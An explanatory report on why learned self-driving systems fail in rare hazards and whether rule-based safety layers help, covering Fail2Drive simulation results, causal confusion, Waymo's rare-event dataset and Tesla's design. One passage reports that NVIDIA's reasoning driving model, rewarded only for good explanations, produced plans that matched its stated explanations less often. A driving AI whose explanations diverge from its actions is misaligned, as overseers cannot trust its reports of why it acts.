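# Self-driving failures in rare, dangerous situations, and whether rule-based safety layers prevent them

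## What end-to-end driving systems and rule layers are

A self-driving system is software that turns data from a car's cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of such software, called Full Self-Driving, to a small group of customers. It could change lanes, follow a route and make left and right turns on city streets. Tesla warned in its *Release Notes* that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

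That warning raises two questions. Why would software that drives competently for thousands of miles fail in the rare situations where a mistake can kill? And can rules that engineers write by hand and run alongside the driving software prevent those failures?

### Modules and learned policies

For about two decades, most developers split driving into a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses the car's trajectory (its path and timing) for those seconds, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. When a modular car makes a mistake, engineers can usually trace it to a particular module, for example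 to perception missing a cyclist or planning leaving too little room.

Modular systems are weak where one module passes information to the next. A perception module typically passes on only a labelled box around each object, so later modules lose the rest of the scene. Errors also carry forward. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small early error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The planning rules are also incomplete, because nobody can write one for every situation on the road.

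An end-to-end driving policy replaces the chain with a learned model, trained as a whole to map sensor data to a trajectory or directly to steering, throttle and brake commands. As early as 1989, ALVINN, a neural network with 29 hidden units, produced a steering curve from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder. Developers now train such models on millions of hours of driving from large fleets, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla switched to a single network only in 2024, so its 2020 warning applied to software that still contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

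Few current systems are purely end-to-end. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many influential designs keep an internal overhead map of the scene, a list of detected objects, or a safety filter on the output. These designs still count as end-to-end because training tunes the parts jointly for the final driving behaviour, rather than for a detection score that may have little to do with good planning. Other systems run a learned driver alongside a hand-written one. In NVIDIA's design for Mercedes, an evaluator monitors the learned policy's confidence and switches to a conventional, deterministic system when that confidence drops. This is attractive because engineers can trace and predict what the conventional system will do, but the switch helps only if the policy's confidence drops in situations it handles poorly.

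### Imitation and reinforcement

Most policies begin with imitation learning. Developers record an expert driver, usually a human, and adjust the model until its output matches what the expert did in the same situation. Training therefore measures the model's error in situations that the expert got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that when the model drives, its own small errors take it into other situations. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, for example, the model has few recorded examples of how to recover, because experts rarely drift like that. Its next command is likely to be a little worse than the last, which moves the car into even less familiar situations, and the errors compound. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. A good score on recorded data proves little,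 because replaying a recording cannot expose the drift. Developers can expose it with a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next.

Imitation has a less obvious defect called causal confusion, in which the model bases its actions on something that correlates with the driver's actions in the recordings but doesn't cause them. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites the case of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner whose closed-loop performance fell by nearly 10 percentage points when its developers gave it more information about the car's own motion. In recordings, a car that is braking now is nearly always still braking a moment later, so a model can score well on them by continuing whatever the car is doing, without learning why the driver braked.

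Developers can fix some of this while still training by imitation. For ChauffeurNet, an earlier learned planner, they artificially disturbed the training trajectories to provide examples of recovery. The more general remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model drives, mostly in simulation, and receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. It can learn to recover from its own mistakes because it experiences their consequences. *CRAFT* (2026) notes that end-to-end policies are nevertheless still trained largely by imitation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step approach in which developers first use imitation to produce a model that drives like a good human in ordinary traffic, then use reinforcement learning to train it on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic.

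They expect the second step to make such models safer than human drivers, because it rewards safe outcomes rather than imitation of people. They also concede that reward design, simulator realism and computing cost limit the gain. Training in a simulator is also limited to hazards that a fleet has recorded or that a person or program has generated.

### Supervised and driverless cars

The level of automation determines who catches the remaining errors. The industry uses a scale published by SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person constantly supervises and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions but may ask the person to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and hours for which its developer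 has approved it.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving of 2020 was driver assistance despite its name. Tech Brew's *Tesla Releases New Automated Driving Features in Beta* noted at the time that cars that need constant oversight are not self-driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for current supervised systems, which can complete a whole trip through a city while a person watches. That person is the last safety layer and is not very dependable. Edmunds, a car-buying guide, reported that in the 2020 release Tesla checked for hands on the steering wheel but did not use the interior camera to check whether drivers were looking at the road. Crash figures for supervised systems therefore measure the software and its supervisor together.

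A driverless car has no human driver to take over. If its plan fails, the car has to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in a place it identifies as safe. It may also call for remote assistance. Waymo, operator of the largest American driverless taxi service, describes this as a human agent who gives the car extra information in challenging or uncommon situations.

### The long tail and the rule of three

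Engineers call the situations that cause trouble the long tail, meaning the many kinds of events that are each rare but together occur regularly. A driver may see a sofa in the fast lane, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a loose horse once in a lifetime, if ever. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week encounters such events all the time, but rarely the same one twice.

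This makes safety hard to measure. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatality, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatality is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* miles with no fatality, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles.

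Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is below the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years with the same cars.

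The number of fatality-free miles needed also rises as human driving gets safer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, put the rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. By the rule of three, these rates correspond to 252, 273 and 294 million fatality-free miles.

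Waymo has now reached a distance of that order, reporting over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. These are strong results for injuries, which happen often enough to compare. As of March 2026, however, the company considered its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. The 250 million figure is also hard to apply directly to Waymo, for two reasons. NHTSA's rate counts people killed on all US roads, while Waymo compares vehicles involved in crashes within its service areas. The rule of three also assumes one unchanging driver, but Waymo's total combines miles driven by many releases of its software.

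There is far less evidence about any single kind of rare event. A fleet that drives 270 million miles would meet a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles about 27 times. Even if the cars handled every encounter correctly, the rule of three means their true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Anyone who wants to know whether a safety layer works in such a case has to stage it in simulation or on a test track, or learn from real crashes.

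### The forms a rule layer takes

A rule layer is software that uses explicit conditions to check, limit or replace another driving system's decisions. These conditions define a safety envelope, the set of speeds, distances and manoeuvres that the layer treats as safe at a given moment. Designs differ mainly in how much of the driving they take over.

The mildest kind of rule layer limits the learned policy's commands by capping the speed or the sharpness of a turn, or by cutting the throttle. The policy keeps driving within those limits. A more demanding design checks the whole trajectory before the car follows it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare an end-to-end planner's trajectory with the predicted movements of nearby road users and switch to a fallback controller if they find a conflict. The fallback may do no more than bring the car to a controlled stop.

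Last-second braking needs no access to the driving system's plan. The automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars, for example, react to an imminent collision regardless of who or what is driving. A complete backup planner, as in NVIDIA's design, is at the other end of the range. It consists largely of hand-written rules and can keep driving through traffic. Operating limits are also rules, but they act earlier than the others. A ban on driving in snow, for example, removes the need to show that the car can handle it, but the ban protects only if something detects that snow has started.

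A safety layer can detect a danger without being able to make the car act on it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety layers in a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. One layer, which applied a formal rule about safe distances, requested braking. The system then scored that request against the learned planner's proposal, which scored higher, so the car drove on and braked too late to prevent the collisions. Another design, which optimises the car's path around known obstacles, had no active constraint for an obstacle at that moment, so it had nothing to avoid. Only the paper's proposed system avoided the animals, by stopping the car and holding it there until they had crossed.

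Rules used only in training are not part of a rule layer. A developer may penalise collisions in the reward, or add a term to the training objective that discourages leaving the road. The resulting policy may well keep its distance more often, but while the car is driving, no component checks its next move against the rule or intervenes if the policy breaks it. Learned monitors, such as a detector for unfamiliar camera images, are a borderline case. They count as part of a rule layer when an explicit condition on their output, such as a threshold, triggers an action.

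### Missed and false interventions

A rule layer can let a dangerous decision through (a missed intervention) or correct a safe one (a false intervention), for example by braking for a plastic bag. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that capture both kinds of error. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it. Residual hazard is how far the monitored system still falls short of an ideal one, and availability cost is how much performance the monitor takes away. A monitor can make a system less safe, so safety gain can be negative. It ranges from −1 to 1 when safety is scored from 0 to 1.

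A rule can brake needlessly or brake too late, and reducing one error tends to increase the other, because both depend on where the designer sets the threshold. Consider a rule that brakes when an object ahead comes closer than the car's stopping distance. At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), and ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 14 metres. If it brakes at 4, it needs 28 metres. A designer who assumes the stronger braking will get few needless stops, but on a wet road, where the tyres may manage only 5, the car needs 22.5 metres and the rule acts too late. If the designer assumes the weaker braking, the car stops in time but also brakes for many objects that it would have steered around or that would have moved away.

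When dangerous plans are rare, a rule layer's false interventions can far outnumber its correct ones. If one plan in a million is dangerous, and a layer catches 99% of dangerous plans but wrongly rejects one safe plan in a thousand, it will reject about a thousand safe plans for every dangerous one it stops.

The harm from a false intervention depends on what the intervention does. In an experiment with a robot arm, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports that 83 of 180 runs with a deliberate fault and no monitor left the safe region. With the monitor running, an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints, which stops the task for the sake of safety. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an arm on a bench. But a car that locks its brakes on a motorway endangers the people behind it, so a false intervention on the road can reduce safety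 as well as convenience.

Besides moving the threshold, designers can let the safety layer and the learned system share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests this with a safety layer whose responses range from releasing the throttle to emergency braking. When the layer could also use lane information from the learned system, it correctly placed some falsely detected obstacles outside the car's lane, and in many cases it released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. Sending the layer's verified obstacles to the planner also helped, if they arrived soon enough. In one simulator they arrived in time for a new plan, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

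## Why learned drivers fail when a hazard looks unfamiliar: the Fail2Drive tests

Researchers can stage a rare hazard in simulation as often as they like. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does so in CARLA, the simulator used in most academic work on closed-loop driving. In earlier CARLA tests, a model could score well by memorizing scenarios, because developers typically trained their models on the same kinds of scenario they later used for testing.

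Fail2Drive consists of 200 short routes, averaging 219 metres, in 100 matched pairs. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road in the same traffic. One uses only standard CARLA material, which the models were trained on. The other makes one change, drawn from 17 kinds that the standard tests lack. Some changes should not affect the driving, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop. Others put an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane for the car to steer around, or give it an unfamiliar reason to brake, such as a deer crossing the road. The rest require behaviour that the training data rarely or never contained, such as waiting when the road is completely blocked.

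### How the tests score a drive

CARLA's main measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. If a collision multiplies the factor by 0.6, a car that hits something but finishes the route scores 60 out of 100, while a car that stops safely halfway and stays there scores 50.

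The success rate is stricter, because it is the share of routes that a car completes without an infraction. However, it seems to overlook slow driving. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which used Fail2Drive to test a rule-based guard, reports minimum-speed infractions on 72.3% of routes for a model that still succeeded on more than 70%.

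Fail2Drive combines the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR ÷ (DS + SR), which is closer to the lower of the two. A model with a driving score of 80 and a success rate of 40 gets 53, whereas an ordinary average would give 60. A model therefore cannot make up for failing many routes by completing large parts of them.

### What the models lost

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and one hand-written planner. The table gives the harmonic mean for each.

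| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras; includes a language model | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera; built on a vision-language model | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
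| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written) | True state of the simulator | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

On average, the seven learned models lost 16.3%, and their success rates alone fell by 22.8%. Orion lost only 7.7%, but it already failed about half of the familiar routes, so a small loss does not by itself show that a model drives well.

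Of the learned models, PlanT 2.0 scored highest on familiar hazards, but its score fell the most on unfamiliar ones. It is a planner that uses no cameras and gets the exact position of each object from the simulator. Its failures must therefore come from how it learned to respond to objects, not from failing to detect them.

The hand-written planner's performance barely dropped, but this is not a fair comparison of rules and learning because the planner has access to the simulator's true state and the researchers extended it specifically to handle the new hazards. Its result mainly confirms that a car can complete the routes.

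Newer models have raised the scores without clearly reducing the drop from familiar to changed routes. In the public leaderboard figures that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give for late July 2026, the best learned model, BridgeDrive, scored 78.3 on the changed routes. That was about 11 points above TransFuser++ but still 16.1% below BridgeDrive's own score on the familiar routes. TFv6, the successor to TransFuser++, scored 91.7 on familiar routes and 18.4% lower on changed ones. BevAD and AlignDrive dropped less, by 12.2% and 12.9%, but they also scored lower on familiar routes, at 85.3 and 75.2.

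### What a matched pair can isolate

A score on an unusual route alone doesn't show whether the car failed because of the unusual object or because of a tight bend or heavy traffic that would have made it fail anyway. The matched route rules out the second explanation. If a model brakes for a pedestrian but hits a pig at the same spot in the same traffic, it has learned to brake for things that look like pedestrians.

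This reasoning works only when both routes require the same manoeuvre, and in Fail2Drive they sometimes don't. For example, a blocked road is paired with a familiar route where the road is empty. A model that fails on the blocked road may recognise the obstacle but never have learned to stop and wait.

Among the four strongest models, the average loss was 53.6% on routes that called for new behaviour, 33.6% where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and 7.2% where it had to brake for something unfamiliar. The last two figures are better evidence of memorised appearance, because the familiar twin of a new-behaviour route usually contained no comparable hazard. They suggest that these models can often transfer braking to a new kind of object, but can transfer steering around it much less often.

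### Painted walls and missing cones

In the most extreme test, a wall blocks the whole road, and in four cases out of five it carries a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models all scored around 100 on the matched routes and zero on this test. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. Such a picture easily fools a camera, but TransFuser++ failed even though it also has lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to a surface whatever is printed on it.

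Ordinary obstructions also caused collisions. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road, PlanT 2.0's performance fell by 69.5%, although it had their exact positions. TransFuser++'s performance fell by 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

Roadworks show most clearly that the models had learned to change lanes in response to a sign or some cones, rather than to avoid driving into solid objects. In standard CARLA, roadworks come with a large warning sign and a row of cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0. When they kept the sign but removed the cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake and swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

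SimLingo had particular trouble with people walking along the road ahead. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided with them in 87% of cases. SimLingo, which can describe its driving in words, often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist in these cases.

Covering parts of stop signs with snow or stickers made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, went from stop-sign infractions in 6% of cases to 33%, but this was because it stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA penalises but would rarely hurt anyone. Models tended to brake more reliably for animals with long, upright legs, such as deer and zebras, than for pigs and crocodiles.

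A rule layer could help with some of these failures more easily than others. If a model detects a truck and drives at it anyway, a rule that compares the planned path with the list of detected objects can stop the car. In other tests, TransFuser++'s lidar data clearly showed an unfamiliar obstacle, but the model never added the obstacle to its list. A rule that relied on the list would miss it too, so the rule layer would need to read the lidar or radar data directly.

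The researchers limit their claims to simulation because CARLA's graphics are only roughly realistic and its stock of objects is small. The exact percentages probably do not apply to a model trained on millions of real journeys, but the causes of the models' failures are not unique to CARLA.

### How errors compound

One cause is the drift that affects any model trained by imitation. Suppose a model makes *T* decisions during a drive and, in situations the expert would also have met, makes a mistake with probability at most ε each time. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be at most ε*T*.

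In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car in a situation the training data never covered, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at decision *t* of *T* therefore leads to *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes, counting the first. Each possible first mistake has a probability of at most ε, so the expected total is at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2. This bound grows in proportion to ε*T*².

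With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, a car that always recovers makes at most 0.1 mistakes on average over ten seconds, while the worst-case limit is about 5. Doubling the drive to twenty seconds doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to about 20. Most drives involve far fewer mistakes than the worst-case limit because cars often recover from small errors.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a case in which a driving model's early braking led it into danger. In one CARLA scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. The model had learned to recognise the arrangement of parked vehicles, so it sometimes braked before anything moved. CARLA times the manoeuvre according to the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed the manoeuvre, and the car crept closer to the parked vehicle than it had ever been in training. Within about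 6 metres, the model no longer waited for the vehicle and planned to drive into its path at 36 kilometres per hour. A replayed recording would not have revealed this failure, because the vehicle would have pulled out at the same moment whatever the model did.

The same model kept accelerating after collisions. Its training data contained only successful drives, so it had no example of what to do after a crash.

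Longer tests seem to confirm that errors accumulate, but other factors could also explain the results. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that HiP-AD had a driving score of 86.8 on routes of about 150 metres and only 7 on routes of about 2 kilometres. The score would fall on longer routes even if the car made mistakes at a constant rate, because it multiplies penalties together. HiP-AD's training data were also tailored to the short routes.

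Small errors that build up over time can explain only part of the Fail2Drive losses, because the routes are so short. When a model drives straight into a wall within 219 metres, a long series of such errors is usually not the cause.

### Cues that replace causes

Another cause is causal confusion. It is hard to demonstrate in a model that takes camera images as input, because it is difficult to change one thing in an image without disturbing the rest. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or delete one object at a time and see how the plan changed.

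The hand-written expert program that supplied the training data pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the data, a car at an angle to its lane nearly always had a clear road. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees with oncoming traffic still in the way, the model's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The model had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear, so once the car began to pull out, the model no longer reassessed whether to continue.

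When one misleading cue is removed, a model may start relying on another. In early experiments, PlanT 2.0 drove worse when its inputs included its current speed. The researchers attributed this to causal confusion and left the speed out. The final model appeared to infer its speed from the speed limit instead. In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, raising the limit from 50 to 120 kilometres per hour moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian, presumably because cars on faster roads had needed longer to stop.

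Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger identified a related shortcut in 2023. CARLA models receive "target points", widely spaced coordinates that mark the route. Steering towards the next point helps a model recover after drifting, but the model can learn to do this regardless of its surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the next point lay in an adjacent lane, their model steered sharply towards it and ignored the traffic. It also steered sharply towards points that lay inside obstacles.

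The model's driving score on the 2-kilometre routes rose from 34.1 to 42.1 when it received three of these points at a time instead of one and processed them differently. The car also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer steered straight back to the next point, a shortcut that had hidden some of the drift.

### Teachers that see too much

Training data can teach bad habits even when the driving in it is excellent. Most CARLA models learn from a program that reads the simulator's true state, so the program can brake for a pedestrian hidden from the cameras behind a parked van. The model's camera images show only the van, so it cannot learn the actual reason for braking. It may instead learn to brake for vans, or to ignore the example as noise.

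The expert also knows the exact speed and position of every vehicle, so it can pass through gaps with almost no room to spare. A learner that copies its path with a slightly wrong estimate of speed or position hits something. PlanT 2.0 scraped the sides of obstacles for this reason.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect by hiding from the expert any road users outside the learner's camera view. They also made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across traffic. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data. Its driving score on the 2-kilometre routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. On the 150-metre routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

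This is strong evidence that the choice of teacher matters, at least in a simulator with a hand-written expert. How much of this applies to human teachers is unclear, because vans block their view just as they block the model's. The improved model, TFv6, still depended on familiar surroundings. In a town that the researchers had left out of its training, it scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted scale, while a version trained there scored 14.7. TFv6 also lost 18.4% on Fail2Drive.

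### How rare the hard cases are

Very little of what real fleets record is unusual. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the proportion while building *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's public dataset of difficult situations. They searched driving logs with automatic rules for events such as debris in the road, a cyclist losing control or a person directing traffic, and used Gemini, Google's multimodal AI model, to look for particular objects. In a sample of 6.39 million miles, this search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of the selection, which left 0.03% of the driving.

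Rare examples make up only 0.03% of the data, so they barely affect ordinary training, which reduces the average error over all examples. Even if a model's error on a rare example were ten times its error on an ordinary one, the rare examples would contribute only about 0.3% of the total error. Each kind of event is rarer still, because the 0.03% covers everything from loose animals to flooded roads.

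Developers can repeat rare examples or give them extra weight in training, but only for kinds of event they have already collected. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, 2,037 of them for training. When the Waymo team added training on this set to one of its models, the model's score on similar events rose only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10.

### Judging a manoeuvre in an emergency

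That score comes from human ratings. The usual measure compares a planned path with the one the recorded car took, but an emergency may have several good responses. For example, braking behind a fallen scooter and steering around it may both be safe, but the recording shows only one of them.

For each event, trained raters find the moment when the danger becomes visible. They choose three paths, at least one of them good, from a small set of computer-generated candidates. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when faults combine.

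A model gets a path's rating if its own plan stays close enough to that path. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The allowances are smaller at lower speeds. If the plan exceeds either allowance, the rating is multiplied by 0.1^(*d* − 1), where *d* is the larger of the two deviations after each is divided by its allowance. A plan that exceeds the allowance by 20% from a path rated 10 therefore gets 6.3. The model's score is its best result among the three paths, averaged over the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

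This minimum makes the averages look reassuring, because a model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets 4 points. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a simple network given data on the car's own motion but no images scored 7.31, their best model scored 7.76, and the recorded human driving scored 8.10. An average close to the human score is therefore a poor measure of how often a model would do something dangerous. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the model plans from a recording and its plan doesn't affect what happens next.

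Waymo's team had good reason to prefer human judgement to PDMS, a common rule-based score that checks whether a car avoids collisions, stays on the road, makes progress and drives comfortably. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* notes that PDMS wrongly penalises a car for leaving the road to avoid a collision. PDMS also needs precise labels for every hazard, which nobody can supply for a flock of birds.

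In a simulation test reported in the supplement, the path with the best human ratings was also the best on a set of closed-loop measures 82% of the time. Choosing by distance from the recorded path matched those measures 51% of the time. The comparison did not include PDMS, and the closed-loop measures themselves counted leaving the road as a fault, so the objection to PDMS rests on logic and examples rather than a count of its errors. The objection is still serious, and it applies equally to a rule layer. A layer that never lets the car cross the edge of the road will block that manoeuvre even when nothing else could prevent a crash.

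### Larger models and models that reason

One objection is that the models in Fail2Drive are small and learned from a narrow set of scenes. A model with far more data and some general knowledge of the world might recognise a hay bale even if it had never encountered one on the road. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a serious attempt to build such a model. It builds on a vision-language model and uses 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. Before planning the next six seconds, it writes a short explanation, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers.

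NVIDIA tested it in closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult 20-second scenarios and compared it with a version trained on the same data without the explanations.

| Measure | Without reasoning | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
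| The same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The car left the road less often, which is a real improvement. The evidence that it had fewer close encounters is much weaker. NVIDIA describes the change from 4% to 3% as a 25% reduction, but one percentage point of 75 scenarios is less than one scenario, and the margins of error overlap. The at-fault figure hardly changed.

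The simulator also limits what the test can show. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. NVIDIA excluded any event in which the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path, because the images become unreliable there. A large swerve around an unexpected obstacle could easily take the car beyond that limit.

The explanations do not reliably predict what the car will do. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward a small version of the model only for good explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of plans that matched their explanations fell from 62% to 53%. Adding rewards for consistency and safety raised that share to 83%, though about one plan in six still did not match its explanation. Close encounters fell to 3.7%, from 6.9% before reinforcement learning.

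More data also brought diminishing returns. In NVIDIA's experiments with a small model and a fixed amount of training, increasing the data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut the average path error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but increasing it to 2 million cut the error only to 0.874. In a separate comparison, a model fourteen times larger did 11% better. These results are averages over recorded general driving, so they don't show whether scale helps as much in rare cases as in ordinary ones.

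NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests both models for vulnerabilities, reports that Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning to the supervised training used for Alpamayo 1. This could reduce the faults that come from pure imitation, although the reward for Alpamayo-R1 still included a term for staying close to the human driver's path. *ReasonBreak* ran its closed-loop tests on 50 clips. By the rule of three, even no failures in 50 independent clips would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% in situations of that kind, and no failures in NVIDIA's 75 scenarios with a rate of up to 4%.

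## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and the case against hand-written rules

Tesla is testing on public roads whether a large learned model can handle most driving without hand-written rules. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence it compiled to support its application for European approval. That distance gives Tesla far more chances to collect examples of rare events than any academic team has.

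### From separate modules to one network

Tesla adopted end-to-end learning later than some of its rivals. Fortune (2025) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wasn't convinced when he first heard about the British company Wayve's learned approach. Tesla chose a rule-based design with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in 2024, replaced the hand-written planning code for city streets with a neural network trained on video of human driving. Earlier crashes therefore involved software with the same name but a different design.

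Tesla says that a neural network "at the core" of its present system learns to imitate good human driving. The notes to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describe FSD as an end-to-end network that relies on cameras, without radar, lidar or high-definition maps. Tesla argues that such a network is incompatible with traditional rule-based regulation. This argument concerns how regulators should judge the driving, and the car could still contain rules.

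### The limits that Tesla has disclosed

Tesla itself describes several explicit limits. In supervised cars, a monitoring system checks whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car alerts the driver to take over immediately and then slows to a stop. Teslas also have automatic emergency braking. Tesla counts how often it activates while FSD is driving, so at least this safety function works alongside the network.

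NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, asks about another limit, a "Vision Failsafe" that detects when the cameras can't see well enough. It asks what data Tesla trained the failsafe on and at what threshold it triggers. Because it triggers at a threshold, the detector is part of a rule layer. Tesla's robotaxis can also carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, as one did after a puncture in December 2025.

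Tesla has not published a complete description of the software around the network, so there may be further checks on speed, traffic lights or the planned path. Crash reports can't show whether these checks exist, because the same crash can happen whether a rule failed or was never there.

### Why Tesla and Wayve distrust rules

Elluswamy set out Tesla's reasons in a post in October 2025 and in talks in 2026. One reason is that nobody can write down how to weigh every situation on the road. Teslarati quotes him saying that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", a reference to the thought experiment in which every available choice does some harm. His solution is to train on human driving, so that the car learns human priorities without engineers having to spell them out.

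Wayve makes much the same case. According to Fortune, its system is meant to respond to complicated situations as a human driver would, rather than follow rules that may not cover them. During a ride around London in 2024, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that no engineer had programmed behaviour such as the car's speed and choice of lane.

Elluswamy also argues that hand-built interfaces between modules discard information. An animal's posture, for example, may be the best clue to whether it means to cross the road or stay put, but a labelled box leaves posture out. In training, a gradient shows how a small change to each part of a network would affect its error. If the modules are trained separately, planning errors can't be used to adjust perception so that it passes on the missing clue. Tesla's network allows this adjustment because its gradients run from the controls back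 to the sensor inputs.

More data can then improve the whole system, whereas a hand-written planner improves only when somebody rewrites it. This advantage is real but limited. The network may still learn the wrong cue, as the Fail2Drive models did with traffic cones, and the gains from extra data can shrink quickly, as they did in NVIDIA's experiments with a small model. Waymo has also tried pure end-to-end systems and told Axios that they did not meet its safety standard.

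Tesla also argues that good driving sometimes means breaking a rule. It has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car was over the limit. It found that in 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This comparison doesn't show whether the speed was safe.

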